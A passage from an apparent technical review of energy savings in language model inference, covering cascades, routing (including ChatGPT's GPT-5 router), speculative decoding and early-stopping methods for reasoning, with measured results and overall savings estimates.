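Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, built cascades of image classifiers that can decline to answer. They measured coverage at 5% risk, the share of images a classifier can accept if 5% of the accepted ones are wrong. The classifier accepts an image if its uncertainty is below a limit. A second network is most likely to change that decision for images near the limit, so the cascade passes on only those. The most uncertain images stop at the first network because the system would reject them anyway.

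A cascade of two separately trained copies of a network called EfficientNet-B2 had about the same coverage as one larger network, EfficientNet-B4, with less than 30% of the arithmetic. Xia and Bouganis counted operations but didn't measure electricity use.

FrugalGPT, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, was an early cascade for language models that called commercial models one after another to reduce the price of an answer. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) also measured energy. They paired small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with models of 3 to 4 billion from the same family and gave them multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Their cascade sent the larger model the questions with the smallest margin between the small model's two most likely answers.

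The energy test used 1,200 questions, one at a time, on two Nvidia T4 GPUs. Dividing each small model's energy by the large model's gives c, so the results can be compared with the formula:

| Models | c | Saving at d = 0.25, formula | Saving at d = 0.25, measured | Saving at d = 0.5, formula | Saving at d = 0.5, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B and 4B | 0.11 | 64% | 63% | 39% | 37% |
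| Qwen3, 1.7B and 4B | 0.41 | 34% | 29% | 9% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | 0.43 | 32% | 26% | 7% | −0.5% |

The formula slightly overestimates the energy savings because the escalated questions were longer than average. For Llama, much of this came from the mix of languages. When Hossen and colleagues escalated a quarter of the questions in each language separately, the cascade used no more energy than one that escalated questions at random.

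Part of Gemma's large saving comes from a difference in numerical precision, since the larger model ran at 32-bit and the smaller one at 16-bit. The models also scored the listed options without generating any text, so the test covers prefill but not decode.

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the task. With half the questions escalated, the Qwen3 cascade scored 83.2% on sorting texts by topic, close to the larger model's 84.3%. On reading comprehension, the Llama cascade scored 51.6%, compared with 63.5% for the larger model. At that escalation rate, the Llama cascade saved no energy over the three tasks combined, so running the larger model alone would have been better.

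On a test of knowledge and reasoning, the small models' confidence was almost useless. For two of the three families, choosing questions by confidence was no better than choosing them at random. In the fifth of questions where they were most confident, the small models got 63 to 86% wrong. The larger models would have corrected only about a fifth of these errors, because they also got most of the questions wrong. The models were very small and the test was hard, so the results probably understate how well a cascade of stronger models would work.

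Better selection of which questions go to the larger model could still help a great deal. On reading comprehension, a perfect selector that sent half the questions to the larger model would have raised the Qwen3 cascade's score to 79.4%, above the larger model's own 74.5%.

### Routers and measured energy

RouteLLM, by Ong and colleagues, is a well-known router trained on data showing which of two models' answers people prefer. It estimates the chance that the stronger model will give the better answer, and uses that model if the chance is above a threshold. Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues (2026) adapted it to open models in *Measured Joules, Learned Routes* and compared it with other routers, including one they trained on energy measurements.

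First, they ran nine models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 3,000 questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. They recorded whether each answer was right and how much energy the GPU used above idle. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to choose among the nine, with a reward for correct answers that was higher if the chosen model used less energy than the others. These are the results on 913 new questions:

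| Method | Accuracy | GPU energy per answer (J) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the largest model | 73.5% | 5,112 |
| RouteLLM, adapted | 72.1% | 4,959 |
| Always the "medium" model | 79.1% | 4,128 |
| Router that looks up similar past questions | 79.0% | 3,698 |
| Router trained on energy, most accurate version | 60.9% | 1,692 |
| Always Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% | 282 |

RouteLLM used only 3% less energy than always using the largest model. The router that looks up similar questions used 28% less and was more accurate. Most of that gain was available without a router, because always using the "medium" model matched the router's accuracy with about 12% more energy.

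Qwen2.5 7B alone was more accurate on average than the trained router and used a sixth of the energy. Siddiqui and colleagues object that this model scored only 26.2% on one set of difficult reasoning tasks, where their router scored 52.4%. That difference matters for a service that receives many such questions, but other services may save more energy by choosing a good single model than by building a router. The energy figures also leave out the energy used by the router itself and the idle power of keeping several models ready.

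### Why price is a poor stand-in for energy

Many studies of cascades and routers report savings in money, which can differ widely from savings in electricity. A price covers chips, staff and profit as well as electricity, and a provider can change it without changing the hardware.

Most providers also charge a fixed rate per token, while the energy per token depends on the task. In tests by Chung and colleagues, Qwen3 32B used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary chat and 0.312 on reasoning problems, with the largest batches possible for each. The reasoning answers used 23 times as much energy in total but contained about 11 times as many tokens, so a customer charged per output token would pay about 11 times as much for them.

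Model size is not a reliable substitute either. In the tests by Siddiqui and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B averaged 56 joules per answer, while a Qwen model a quarter of its size averaged 66. On one school mathematics question, the Qwen model gave the right answer using 82 joules. DeepSeek-R1 8B also got it right but used 2,864 joules, while Llama 3.1 8B used 638 and got it wrong.

### The router in ChatGPT

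OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 system card*, the router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it on how often users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) gives the purpose as freeing users from having to choose the "right" model themselves. OpenAI did not present the router as a way to save electricity.

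Many users disliked the change. OpenAI had removed older models without warning, and some people had grown attached to GPT-4o's personality (Platformer, *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). The router also malfunctioned at launch. Altman admitted that it "wasn't working as intended" and made GPT-5 appear less capable (Windows Report, *OpenAI to Bring Back GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash*). Fortune (2025) reports that Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, has found routing inconsistent in his lab's research.

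Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and brought back a menu, whose options Samaa TV lists as Auto, Fast and Thinking. Auto still used the router. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on the free and cheapest paid plans to reasoning models and made the fast model their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents this as a way to save money. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) gives another, compatible reason: fewer people used ChatGPT each day, because they preferred quick answers to better ones.

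According to the same article, the router raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months. If a reasoning answer uses 13 times as much energy as a short one, as Oviedo and colleagues calculated, going from 1% to 7% raises the average energy per query by about 64%. A router uses less electricity than sending every query to the large model, but it can increase electricity use if most people were using the small one before.

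ChatGPT now assigns models largely by subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that since October 2026, free users and those on the cheapest paid plan have used GPT-6 Luna, while other paid users have used GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chat. Both models have reasoning levels from Instant to Extra High. The announcement doesn't mention automatic switching between the models. Google's Gemini app routes prompts, but Elsworth and colleagues don't describe how it chooses a model.

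### Letting a small model guess ahead

In speculative decoding, a small model called the drafter guesses the next several tokens. The large model can check all of these guesses in a single pass, just as it processes a prompt. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own.

If the large model always picks its most likely token, it accepts a guess only when it would have picked the same one. If it chooses tokens with some randomness, the software uses this rule:

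chance of accepting a guess = the smaller of 1 and (large model's probability / drafter's probability)

Suppose the drafter gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, while the large model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The software accepts a guess of "yes" 75% of the time, so "yes" appears with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. It always accepts "no" and writes "no" whenever it rejects "yes", so "no" appears with probability 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and both probabilities match the large model's.

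If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, independently of the others, and the drafter makes k guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is:

tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and four guesses, this is 3.36 tokens. The large model processes five tokens to produce them (the four guesses and the token before them), so it does about 49% more arithmetic per token produced, in addition to the drafter's work. But it reads its weights once instead of 3.36 times.

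At small batches, doing extra arithmetic to avoid memory reads saves energy. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements on an Nvidia chip of about 93 picojoules to read a byte from memory and 0.5 for a 16-bit arithmetic operation. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, so reading it uses nearly 200 times as much energy as the multiplication and addition that follow.

Ma and colleagues tested five kinds of drafter on 11 recent open models, with H100 and H200 chips and ordinary serving software. The table gives GPU energy per token for writing code, in joules, with the drafter that saved the most in each case:

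| Model | 1 request, no drafter | 1 request, with drafter | 64 requests, no drafter | 64 requests, with drafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.65 | 2.91 | 0.521 | 0.254 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.10 | 1.23 | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.77 | 0.757 | 0.052 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B (mixture of experts) | 1.60 | 1.12 | 0.192 | 0.104 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (mixture of experts) | 2.12 | 1.73 | 0.180 | 0.153 |

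With one request at a time, the best drafter saved a median of 54% across the 11 models. Mixture-of-experts models saved less, because guessed tokens, like the tokens in a batch, may need different experts.

### Why the gain shrinks in large batches

Batching and speculative decoding both spread each reading of the weights over more tokens. Once 64 requests share a reading, a drafter can save little more, and the large model still has to check every guess for every request. At that batch size, the best drafter cut energy use by 15 to 52%, while some others increased it.

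Long guesses are the main reason a drafter can increase energy use in large batches. The drafter DFlash gives the large model 16 tokens to check per request, so a batch of 32 requests contains 512 tokens. On Qwen3 4B, that was enough to make the H100 compute-bound. The model accepted fewer than three of the 16 tokens, and drafting began to use more energy than it saved at a batch size between 16 and 32 requests. On the H200, which reads memory faster, this happened at 16 requests. A drafter that proposes fewer tokens can therefore save more energy in a large batch, even if the model accepts fewer tokens per pass.

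*Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern earlier. Speculative decoding saved up to 29% of the energy with batches of 16 or fewer requests, but used 26% more with batches of 128. The newer results are better at large batches, at least up to the 64 requests that Ma and colleagues tested with short prompts. With long prompts, reading the KV caches keeps decoding memory-bound, so speculative decoding may remain useful in larger batches.

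A bigger batch usually saves far more energy than a drafter, but speculative decoding also makes each answer arrive sooner, which a bigger batch doesn't. Ma and colleagues compared the most efficient set-ups with and without a drafter that averaged at most 25 milliseconds per token. On ten of the 11 models, the set-up with a drafter used 18 to 69% less energy. The eleventh, Gemma 4 31B, could meet the limit only with a drafter.

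### Does speculative decoding exploit low uncertainty?

A drafter usually guesses right when the next token is obvious, so predictable text needs fewer passes through the large model. In tests by Ma and colleagues, every drafter had more guesses accepted on code than on conversation. A drafter trained for Qwen3-Coder produced 5.9 tokens per pass on code but only 2 to 3 on conversation. With 64 requests, it saved 51% of the energy on code but increased energy use on conversation.

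The saving depends on how closely the two models agree, rather than on how confident the drafter is. Suppose both models predict a fair coin flip and give heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. The acceptance rule keeps every guess, whereas a cascade would run the large model and get no better prediction. If the drafter is confident but wrong, the large model rejects the guess, so the mistake wastes some electricity but never reaches the user.

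Some systems also use the drafter's confidence directly to decide how many guesses are worth checking. Ma and colleagues tried this with a drafter called DSpark. The software estimated that checking one more token on an H100 would lengthen a step by only a small fraction of a per cent, so it checked every guess at every batch size. In large batches, the energy saving was a few percentage points lower than without this feature.

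## Deciding when a model has reasoned long enough

A reasoning model can also use less electricity by writing less before it answers. This avoids the problems that skipping layers causes in a batch, because every token still passes through all the layers. Ending the reasoning early also frees a place in the batch and cuts the late tokens, which use the most energy. The hard part is telling when more reasoning would no longer improve the answer.

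### Whether to reason at all

The simplest decision is whether to turn reasoning on at all, which a user or a system makes before the model generates its first token. Luo and colleagues measured the difference on their 27-billion-parameter model, running one request at a time. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, the server used 87 watt-hours per problem with reasoning on and 49.5 with it off. On MATH-500, which contains easier competition problems, it used 14.9 with reasoning on and 12.3 with it off. Energy per token differed by at most 0.4% between the two modes, so the savings of 43% and 18% came from shorter answers.

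Unlike those measurements, Yang and Armour's cover accuracy as well as energy. In their main comparison of 82 set-ups, 61 used more energy than another set-up that scored at least as well. Of the remaining 21, 15 ran without reasoning.

The gain from reasoning depends heavily on the subject. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* tested a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, which it could otherwise answer with a single letter. Reasoning step by step almost quadrupled its accuracy in mathematics but barely changed it in the humanities. In computer science, accuracy rose from 38% to 43%, while energy use rose about 140-fold. When neither model reasoned, an 8-billion-parameter model used only 42% more energy than the small one, and it scored 56% on the same questions.

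### Stopping partway through

Other methods let the model start reasoning and look for a good point to stop. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, describe the loop that these methods share:

1. The model reasons until it reaches a checkpoint, which may come every 128 tokens or at a word such as "wait" or "but".
2. The software estimates whether the model is ready to answer.
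3. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and the model writes its final answer.
4. Otherwise, the model continues reasoning from the checkpoint.

The marker matters because a model that runs out of tokens while reasoning gives no answer. Verma limited Qwen3 8B to 256 tokens with reasoning on. Every response hit the limit while the model was still reasoning, and accuracy was 8.4%.

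A method called DEER estimates a model's confidence from a trial answer. At each checkpoint, the model writes the first few tokens of an answer, and DEER takes the geometric mean of the highest probability at each token. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, the result is the cube root of their product, 0.953. This is just above DEER's threshold of 0.95, so the model stops reasoning. DynaSor instead compares trial answers and stops the model when four of the last five agree.

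Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, avoid writing a trial answer. At each checkpoint, their software inserts the end-of-reasoning marker and calculates the entropy of the next token. It stops the reasoning once this entropy no longer varies much between checkpoints. The rule would therefore also stop a model that was asked to predict a coin toss, where entropy stays high however long the model reasons. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, it cut token use by 12 to 22% with no loss of accuracy, but the researchers did not measure energy. They also showed that a small local model can calculate the signal for a closed model such as Claude 3.7, whose probabilities customers can't see.

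Trial answers use electricity too. Generating a 20-token trial answer every 128 tokens increases the total number of tokens by as much as 16%, so the method has to shorten the reasoning by about 14% before it saves anything. Another method, Answer Convergence, stops the reasoning after ten matching trial answers in a row. With one check every 128 tokens, the model writes more than a thousand tokens after its answer has settled.

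### The same rules on new models and tasks

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten stopping methods on five open models and eight sets of questions. They recorded each model's full reasoning once and tested every method on that same text. They counted the tokens in trial answers as well as in the reasoning and the final answer. For comparison, they gave each model 12 reasoning budgets, from 512 to 32,768 tokens, and used an oracle to select the smallest one that produced the right answer.

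The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models:

| Method | GPT-OSS 20B, maths and science | Qwen3.5 4B, maths and science | Qwen3.5 4B, code | Qwen3.5 4B, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 38.1 | 46.9 | 25.4 | 52.4 |
| Full reasoning | 82.4 | 80.2 | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Statistical Early Exit | 82.4 | 80.2 | 42.6 | 57.3 |
| DEER | 77.3 | 68.6 | 37.0 | 46.5 |
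| EntroCut (entropy) | 77.3 | 70.0 | 32.3 | 45.9 |
| CoDE-Stop | 60.1 | 53.2 | 31.6 | 45.5 |
| Oracle | 89.4 | 86.5 | 51.8 | 68.3 |

Statistical Early Exit kept the accuracy of full reasoning but saved few tokens. The other three methods in the table saved more tokens but lost accuracy in nearly every case. On factual questions, they made Qwen3.5 4B less accurate than it was with no reasoning, and DEER and EntroCut also used substantially more tokens than answering directly.

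These results are much worse than those usually reported for a new method. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026), which introduced CoDE-Stop, reports 25 to 50% fewer tokens and a better balance of accuracy and computing than earlier methods. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, CoDE-Stop lost 22 points on mathematics and 27 on science. They used the same thresholds for all five models, so tuning them for each model might have helped, but a chatbot's operator can't tune a threshold for every kind of question the chatbot receives.

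A confidence signal can fail on a new task, such as writing code. The first 20 tokens of a program are usually imports and the opening line of a function, which a model writes confidently whether or not it has solved the problem. Nguyen and colleagues therefore allowed trial answers of 100 tokens for code, but most methods still did badly.

For most methods, the most common failure was stopping before the model had reached a reliable answer. Stopping late is also risky, because further reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. After a correct attempt, the share of later attempts that were wrong ranged from under 1% for GPT-OSS 20B on AIME to 21% for another model on a test of factual errors. Reasoning less can therefore improve accuracy in principle, and the oracle beat full reasoning in every column of the table. Part of its lead is luck, though, because a model that is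 only guessing on a yes-or-no question will probably be right at at least one of the 12 budgets.

Forcing a model to stop reasoning doesn't always work. When Qwen3.5 4B was made to stop early, nearly half of its final answers contained words such as "wait" or other signs that it was still working on the problem. This adds back some of the tokens that the method removed from the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues also asked another language model to judge how well the shortened reasoning supported the answer. Even when the answer was right, the judge rated the support weaker than with full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons. This matters more to a user who wants to check the reasoning than to one who only needs the answer.

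### Asking for several answers

A system that takes a vote among several answers can also save energy by stopping once the first few agree. Later variants estimate the question's difficulty first or give confident answers more weight, according to *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026). *ATEST* (2026) argues that such methods account only for whether another answer would change the vote, not for the GPU resources needed to generate it at that moment.

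The energy a model uses to produce several answers depends on whether it generates them together or one after another. In *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026) had two small models answer school mathematics problems up to eight times each. Using eight answers instead of one raised accuracy from 81.4% to 89.8% for Phi-3-mini and from 51.4% to 69.8% for Qwen2.5 1.5B. On the same type of GPU, generating the eight answers one after another used 4.6 to 4.9 times as much energy as generating them together, although the number of tokens was almost the same.

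They also measured how GPU energy grows with the number of answers generated together. The two models ran on different chips, so only the figures within a column are comparable:

| Answers generated together | Phi-3-mini, energy per question (J) | Qwen2.5 1.5B, energy per question (J) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 631 | 596 |
| 2 | 795 | 670 |
| 4 | 974 | 802 |
| 8 | 1,286 | 975 |

By these figures, drawing answers one at a time can take more energy than drawing them all at once. With Qwen, a method that draws one at a time needs at least two answers to see whether they agree, which takes 2 × 596 = 1,192 joules. Drawing all eight at once takes 975 joules.

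Drawing the first two answers together is better, but how much it helps depends on how often they agree. With Phi, the stronger model, they disagreed on 25% of problems. If the system then drew six more, using an amount of energy between the figures for four and eight, the average would be about 1,080 joules per question, 16% less than always drawing eight. With Qwen, the weaker model, the first two disagreed on 63% of problems, so the average would be about 1,230 joules, 26% more than always drawing eight.

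This calculation applies to a GPU that handles one question at a time. On a busy server, other users' requests fill the batch, so generating answers one after another wastes much less energy, and skipping an unnecessary answer saves more. Kashaniyan and Jannesari did not test this case.

### Giving up on weak attempts

Fu, Wang and colleagues combined repeated answers with early stopping in a method called DeepConf, which they introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025). It measures confidence at each token from the probabilities of the k most likely candidates:

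token confidence = −(average of log p over the k candidates)

When one token is almost certain, the other candidates have tiny probabilities and very negative logarithms, so the confidence is high. The method then works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 complete chains of reasoning for the question.
2. The software averages each chain's confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, and scores the chain by its lowest average.
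3. It sets a threshold from the 16 scores. In the strict version, only the best 10% of these chains would pass. In the cautious version, 90% would.
4. The model starts new chains, and the software ends any chain whose confidence falls below the threshold.
5. The finished chains vote, with more weight for confident ones. The process ends when one answer has 95% of the vote or the model has started 512 chains.

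The table compares DeepConf with an ordinary vote among 512 chains. HMMT is another mathematics competition.

| Model and test | Ordinary vote, accuracy | Cautious: tokens saved | Cautious: accuracy | Strict: tokens saved | Strict: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 56% | 97.0% | 85% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 32% | 93.0% | 76% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek 8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 59% | 86.7% | 78% | 92.5% |
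| DeepSeek 8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 24% | 70.0% | 64% | 77.6% |

The cautious version saved the least on HMMT, which was harder for both models. The strict version saved more but lost accuracy on some tests because the models were sometimes confident in wrong reasoning chains. Fu and colleagues call this a key limitation.

The savings are also measured against a very wasteful baseline. An 85% saving on 512 chains still leaves tokens equal to about 78 full chains per question. A single chain from GPT-OSS 120B answered 91.8% of AIME 2025 questions correctly, and for most questions, few people would want to use 78 times the tokens to gain six points of accuracy. The study counted tokens and did not measure electricity.

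In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) questions whether DeepConf's score measures confidence. A long chain has more chances to contain a low-confidence stretch, so its lowest average tends to be lower. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems, shorter chains were more often right, and ranking chains by length alone worked at least as well as DeepConf's score. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score was no better than chance. Drawing fewer chains was also at least as good as stopping them early. With half the tokens on MATH-500 problems, drawing fewer chains reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for the best early-stopping rule.

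The model was small and the differences were modest, so this doesn't refute the results for larger models. Fu and colleagues compared DeepSeek 8B with ordinary votes that reached the same accuracy, and the strict version still used 63% fewer tokens on average. But any study of confidence-based stopping should test whether length explains its results, because that explanation is so simple.

DeepConf stops when confidence is low, whereas DEER stops when it is high. Both can make sense, because more computing helps little when the answer is already right or when the model is unlikely to find it. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) therefore uses two thresholds. The upper one ends the reasoning when the model is confident, and the lower one ends it when confidence keeps fluctuating but never gets high enough. Without a lower threshold, the model keeps reasoning to the token limit on problems it can't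 solve, so those problems use the most energy.

Stopping agents early when they are likely to fail has also saved measured energy. In *AgentStop*, Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) ran agents on an Apple laptop and recorded its power ten times a second. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, 81% of runs failed. Failed runs used 3.0 watt-hours on average, compared with 1.5 for successful ones. The researchers trained a small program to predict failure from the least likely tokens in each step, the length of the steps and signs that the agent was repeating itself. Each prediction used less than 0.01 milliwatt-hours.

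Pham and colleagues found that stopping runs that looked likely to fail would have cut the energy wasted on failures by 15 to 20%, while turning fewer than 5% of successful runs into failures. This held for coding and for questions that needed a web search. They ran each task once and calculated what stopping would have saved, so they have not tested the system live. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the predictions were no better than guessing, because the model's confidence looked much the same in successful and failed runs. If the threshold was too aggressive, the system could even increase the waste, because stopping a run that would have succeeded wastes the energy already used on it.

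### Training a model to stop by itself

Developers can also train a model to reason more briefly, so that the serving software needs no trial answers or thresholds. One way is to reward right answers and subtract a penalty for length:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − λ × (number of tokens)

If λ is 0.01 per thousand tokens, another thousand tokens are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than one percentage point. The result depends on the λ that developers choose, as with Graves's penalty on extra steps.

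*ESTAR* (2026) explores training the model to propose stopping points, which narrows the search for a good one. *TERMINATOR* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate predictor to detect when the answer has appeared. Preparing the training data took about 1,416 GPU-hours. If the predictor shortens 16,000-token reasoning chains by 30%, it has to handle about 200,000 prompts to save as much computing as the data preparation used. A large provider would reach this number quickly, but a small one might replace the model before then.

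The predictor also has to work on questions unlike its training data. Nguyen and colleagues retrained TERMINATOR on mathematics problems for each of their five models. GPT-OSS 20B scored 45.0% on mathematics and science with TERMINATOR, compared with 82.4% with full reasoning.

### Uncertain, or just wordy?

A model may stop early because it was confident, or because it had been writing more than it needed. If models simply write too much, developers can save energy by making every answer shorter, without measuring uncertainty.

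Much of the reasoning text seems unnecessary. In ESTAR's tests, 71% of reasoning chains had reached their final answer by the halfway point. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that many answers never change during the reasoning, and that models write a large share of their tokens after the last change. However, a settled answer can be wrong, and the extra text may include checks that occasionally catch a mistake.

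A fair test compares an adaptive method with a fixed limit that uses the same amount of computing. If the method only removes unnecessary reasoning, it will do no better than the limit. In Mallappa's tests, confidence-based stopping did no better than sampling fewer reasoning chains. In Conformal Thinking, by contrast, assigning each question its own number of tokens matches the accuracy of a fixed budget with fewer tokens in total.

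One study, *Intelligence per Iteration* (2026), has made this comparison with measured energy, though for looped models that solve puzzles without writing out their reasoning. It compares halting with the best fixed number of passes, chosen using the right answers. On a Jetson AGX, a small Nvidia computer, a Sudoku model that decided when to halt needed about half as many passes on average and less than half the energy. All of the saving came from puzzles on which the model halted early, and it ran to the limit on every puzzle it failed to solve. In one case on the smaller Jetson Nano, a low fixed number of passes was just as accurate, and halting saved nothing.

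Measuring a model's confidence is worthwhile when questions vary widely in difficulty and the measure can be used to separate easy questions from hard ones. When most of the saving comes from cutting unnecessary reasoning, a shorter default reasoning length is simpler and has no confidence threshold that can fail on a new task.

### Effort settings in products

Commercial models, including those in ChatGPT, let users choose how much the model reasons. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested a model with thinking switched off and at low, medium and high effort. The average decision cost 0.031 cents with thinking off, 0.055 at low effort and 0.075 at high effort. The share of answers that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8% at low effort to 91.1% at high effort. In an early test from the same paper, on Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, low effort seemed to improve decisions about when to stop, but the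 result was not statistically conclusive.

These are prices, which are at best a rough guide to electricity use. An effort level also adapts only partly to the question. The user sets it without knowing how hard the question will be for the model, although at the same level a model will usually write less for an easy question.

The median energy figures from Google and OpenAI combine all effort levels, so they don't show how much energy a lower level saves. The Rhode Island lab estimates that GPT-5 uses about seven times as much energy on a medium-length query with high reasoning as with minimal reasoning.

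## Other ways to save energy, and whether cheaper queries lower the total

Adaptive methods, which compute less when a model is confident, are only one way to save electricity. Developers can also train smaller models, store weights in fewer bits and buy better chips, none of which requires telling easy questions from hard ones. These improvements have recently cut energy per query by more than adaptive methods have. But if either kind of saving makes queries cheaper and people send more of them, total electricity use could stay the same or even rise.

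### Google's 33-fold reduction

Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of machines. These multiply to about 32, nearly the whole reduction.

Outsiders can't break down the factor of 23 further, because Elsworth and colleagues list mixture-of-experts designs, lower numerical precision, speculative decoding and smaller models without saying how much each contributed. They also list "hybrid reasoning", which presumably means a model can answer with or without reasoning, but they don't explain whether the model's confidence affects that choice.

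The starting point was also very high. If the median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours after a 33-fold reduction, it used about 7.9 watt-hours before, roughly 26 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. A company whose service was already efficient couldn't expect a similar fall. Part of the fall may also come from prompts shifting to smaller models. Google still used the same comparison on its sustainability website in 2026, with a warning that the median may change as models and user behaviour change.

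### Savings available to other companies

Oviedo and colleagues collected published results on improvements that companies have already adopted or could adopt soon. They turned these into ranges and applied each range separately to their median query of 0.31 watt-hours:

| Where the improvement is made | Reduction in energy | Median query afterwards (Wh) | Adaptive methods included |
|---|---|---|---|
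| Model | 1.5 to 10 times | 0.08 | Control of reasoning length |
| Serving software | 1.5 to 5 times | 0.11 | Routing, switching reasoning on or off, DeepConf |
| Hardware and data centre | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 0.16 | None |

Among changes to the model, distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, saves the most energy. Oviedo and colleagues put the saving at a factor of 5 to 10. They cite Google's paper, by Elsworth and colleagues, but that paper gives no separate figure for distillation. Controlling the length of reasoning removes up to 40% of tokens, a factor of about 1.7, which is near the bottom of the range of savings from changes to the model.

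Lowering a model's numerical precision means storing its numbers in fewer bits, so the chip moves less data for each token. In tests by Yang and Armour, running with 8-bit weights used about a quarter less GPU energy than running with 16-bit weights, with no measurable change in scores.

Adaptive methods matter more in the serving range. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that switching reasoning off cuts a query's energy use by a factor of at least five, and they cite routers that cut costs by a factor of two to four while keeping 97% of response quality. They also credit DeepConf with making queries about five times shorter, but the baseline is a vote among hundreds of reasoning chains.

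Hardware improvements apply to every query. An Nvidia B200 chip produces about three times as many tokens per second as an H100 on Llama 3.1 405B. It also draws more power, so Oviedo and colleagues assume that energy efficiency improves by less than threefold.

### Why the savings overlap

When two methods remove some of the same waste, they save less together than their separate savings suggest. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens per answer, 400 of them unnecessary, and a perfect stopping rule would remove all 400. If better training has already removed 300 of the unnecessary tokens, the stopping rule can remove only the other 100, which leaves 600. Treating the separate savings of 30% and 40% as independent would have predicted 420 tokens (1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6).

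Cascades also save less energy when the large model becomes more efficient. In the earlier example, the small model used a tenth as much energy as the large one, and the cascade saved 60%. If distillation halves the large model's energy, the small model uses a fifth as much as the large one, and the cascade saves 50%. The saving per query falls from 0.6 to 0.25 of the large model's original energy.

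Some savings multiply when combined. A chip that uses half as much energy per token halves the energy of both short and long answers, so the adaptive method still saves the same percentage but fewer watt-hours. Cutting 40% from Oviedo and colleagues' median reasoning query of 3.91 watt-hours saves 1.6 watt-hours. After an eightfold improvement from other sources, the same 40% cut saves 0.2 watt-hours.

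Multiplying the three ranges in the table would give a total reduction of between 3 and 125 times. Oviedo and colleagues consider the upper end unrealistic because of overlaps and practical trade-offs, so they combine moderate values instead:

1.5 (hardware) × 2 (serving) × 2.5 (model) ≈ 8 times

2 (hardware) × 2.5 (serving) × 4 (model) = 20 times

They call this range consistent with Google's 33-fold reduction. The comparison only weakly supports the range, because their calculation starts from 0.31 watt-hours, whereas Google started from about 8. Nobody has tested the combination on a single service.

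### What shorter reasoning could save

Oviedo and colleagues assumed a billion queries a day, a tenth of them long. Those long queries use about 1.0 of the 1.7 gigawatt-hours consumed each day. If energy falls in proportion to tokens, cutting the long queries' tokens by 40% would save 0.4 gigawatt-hours a day, roughly a quarter of the total.

The result depends on how common long queries are. Keeping the same energy for each kind of query and changing only the mix gives:

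| Share of queries that are long | Total per day (GWh) | Used by long queries (GWh) | Saved by cutting their tokens 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.0 | 24% |
| 30% | 3.6 | 3.1 | 34% |

A 40% cut is optimistic for a method that must preserve accuracy on every kind of question. The entropy-based stopping rule that shortened mathematical reasoning by 12 to 22% would save 7 to 13% of the total in the middle case. The saving could be somewhat larger on a busy server, because the last tokens of a long answer use the most energy.

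Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a conservative set of general improvements, by a factor of 1.5 to 3, would lower the same 1.7 gigawatt-hours to 0.8. An adaptive method that reduces energy use by a quarter is a useful addition, but it saves less than one ordinary round of improvements to models, software and chips. The saving also applies only to inference, so a company's total AI electricity use would fall by less than a quarter.

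### The rebound effect

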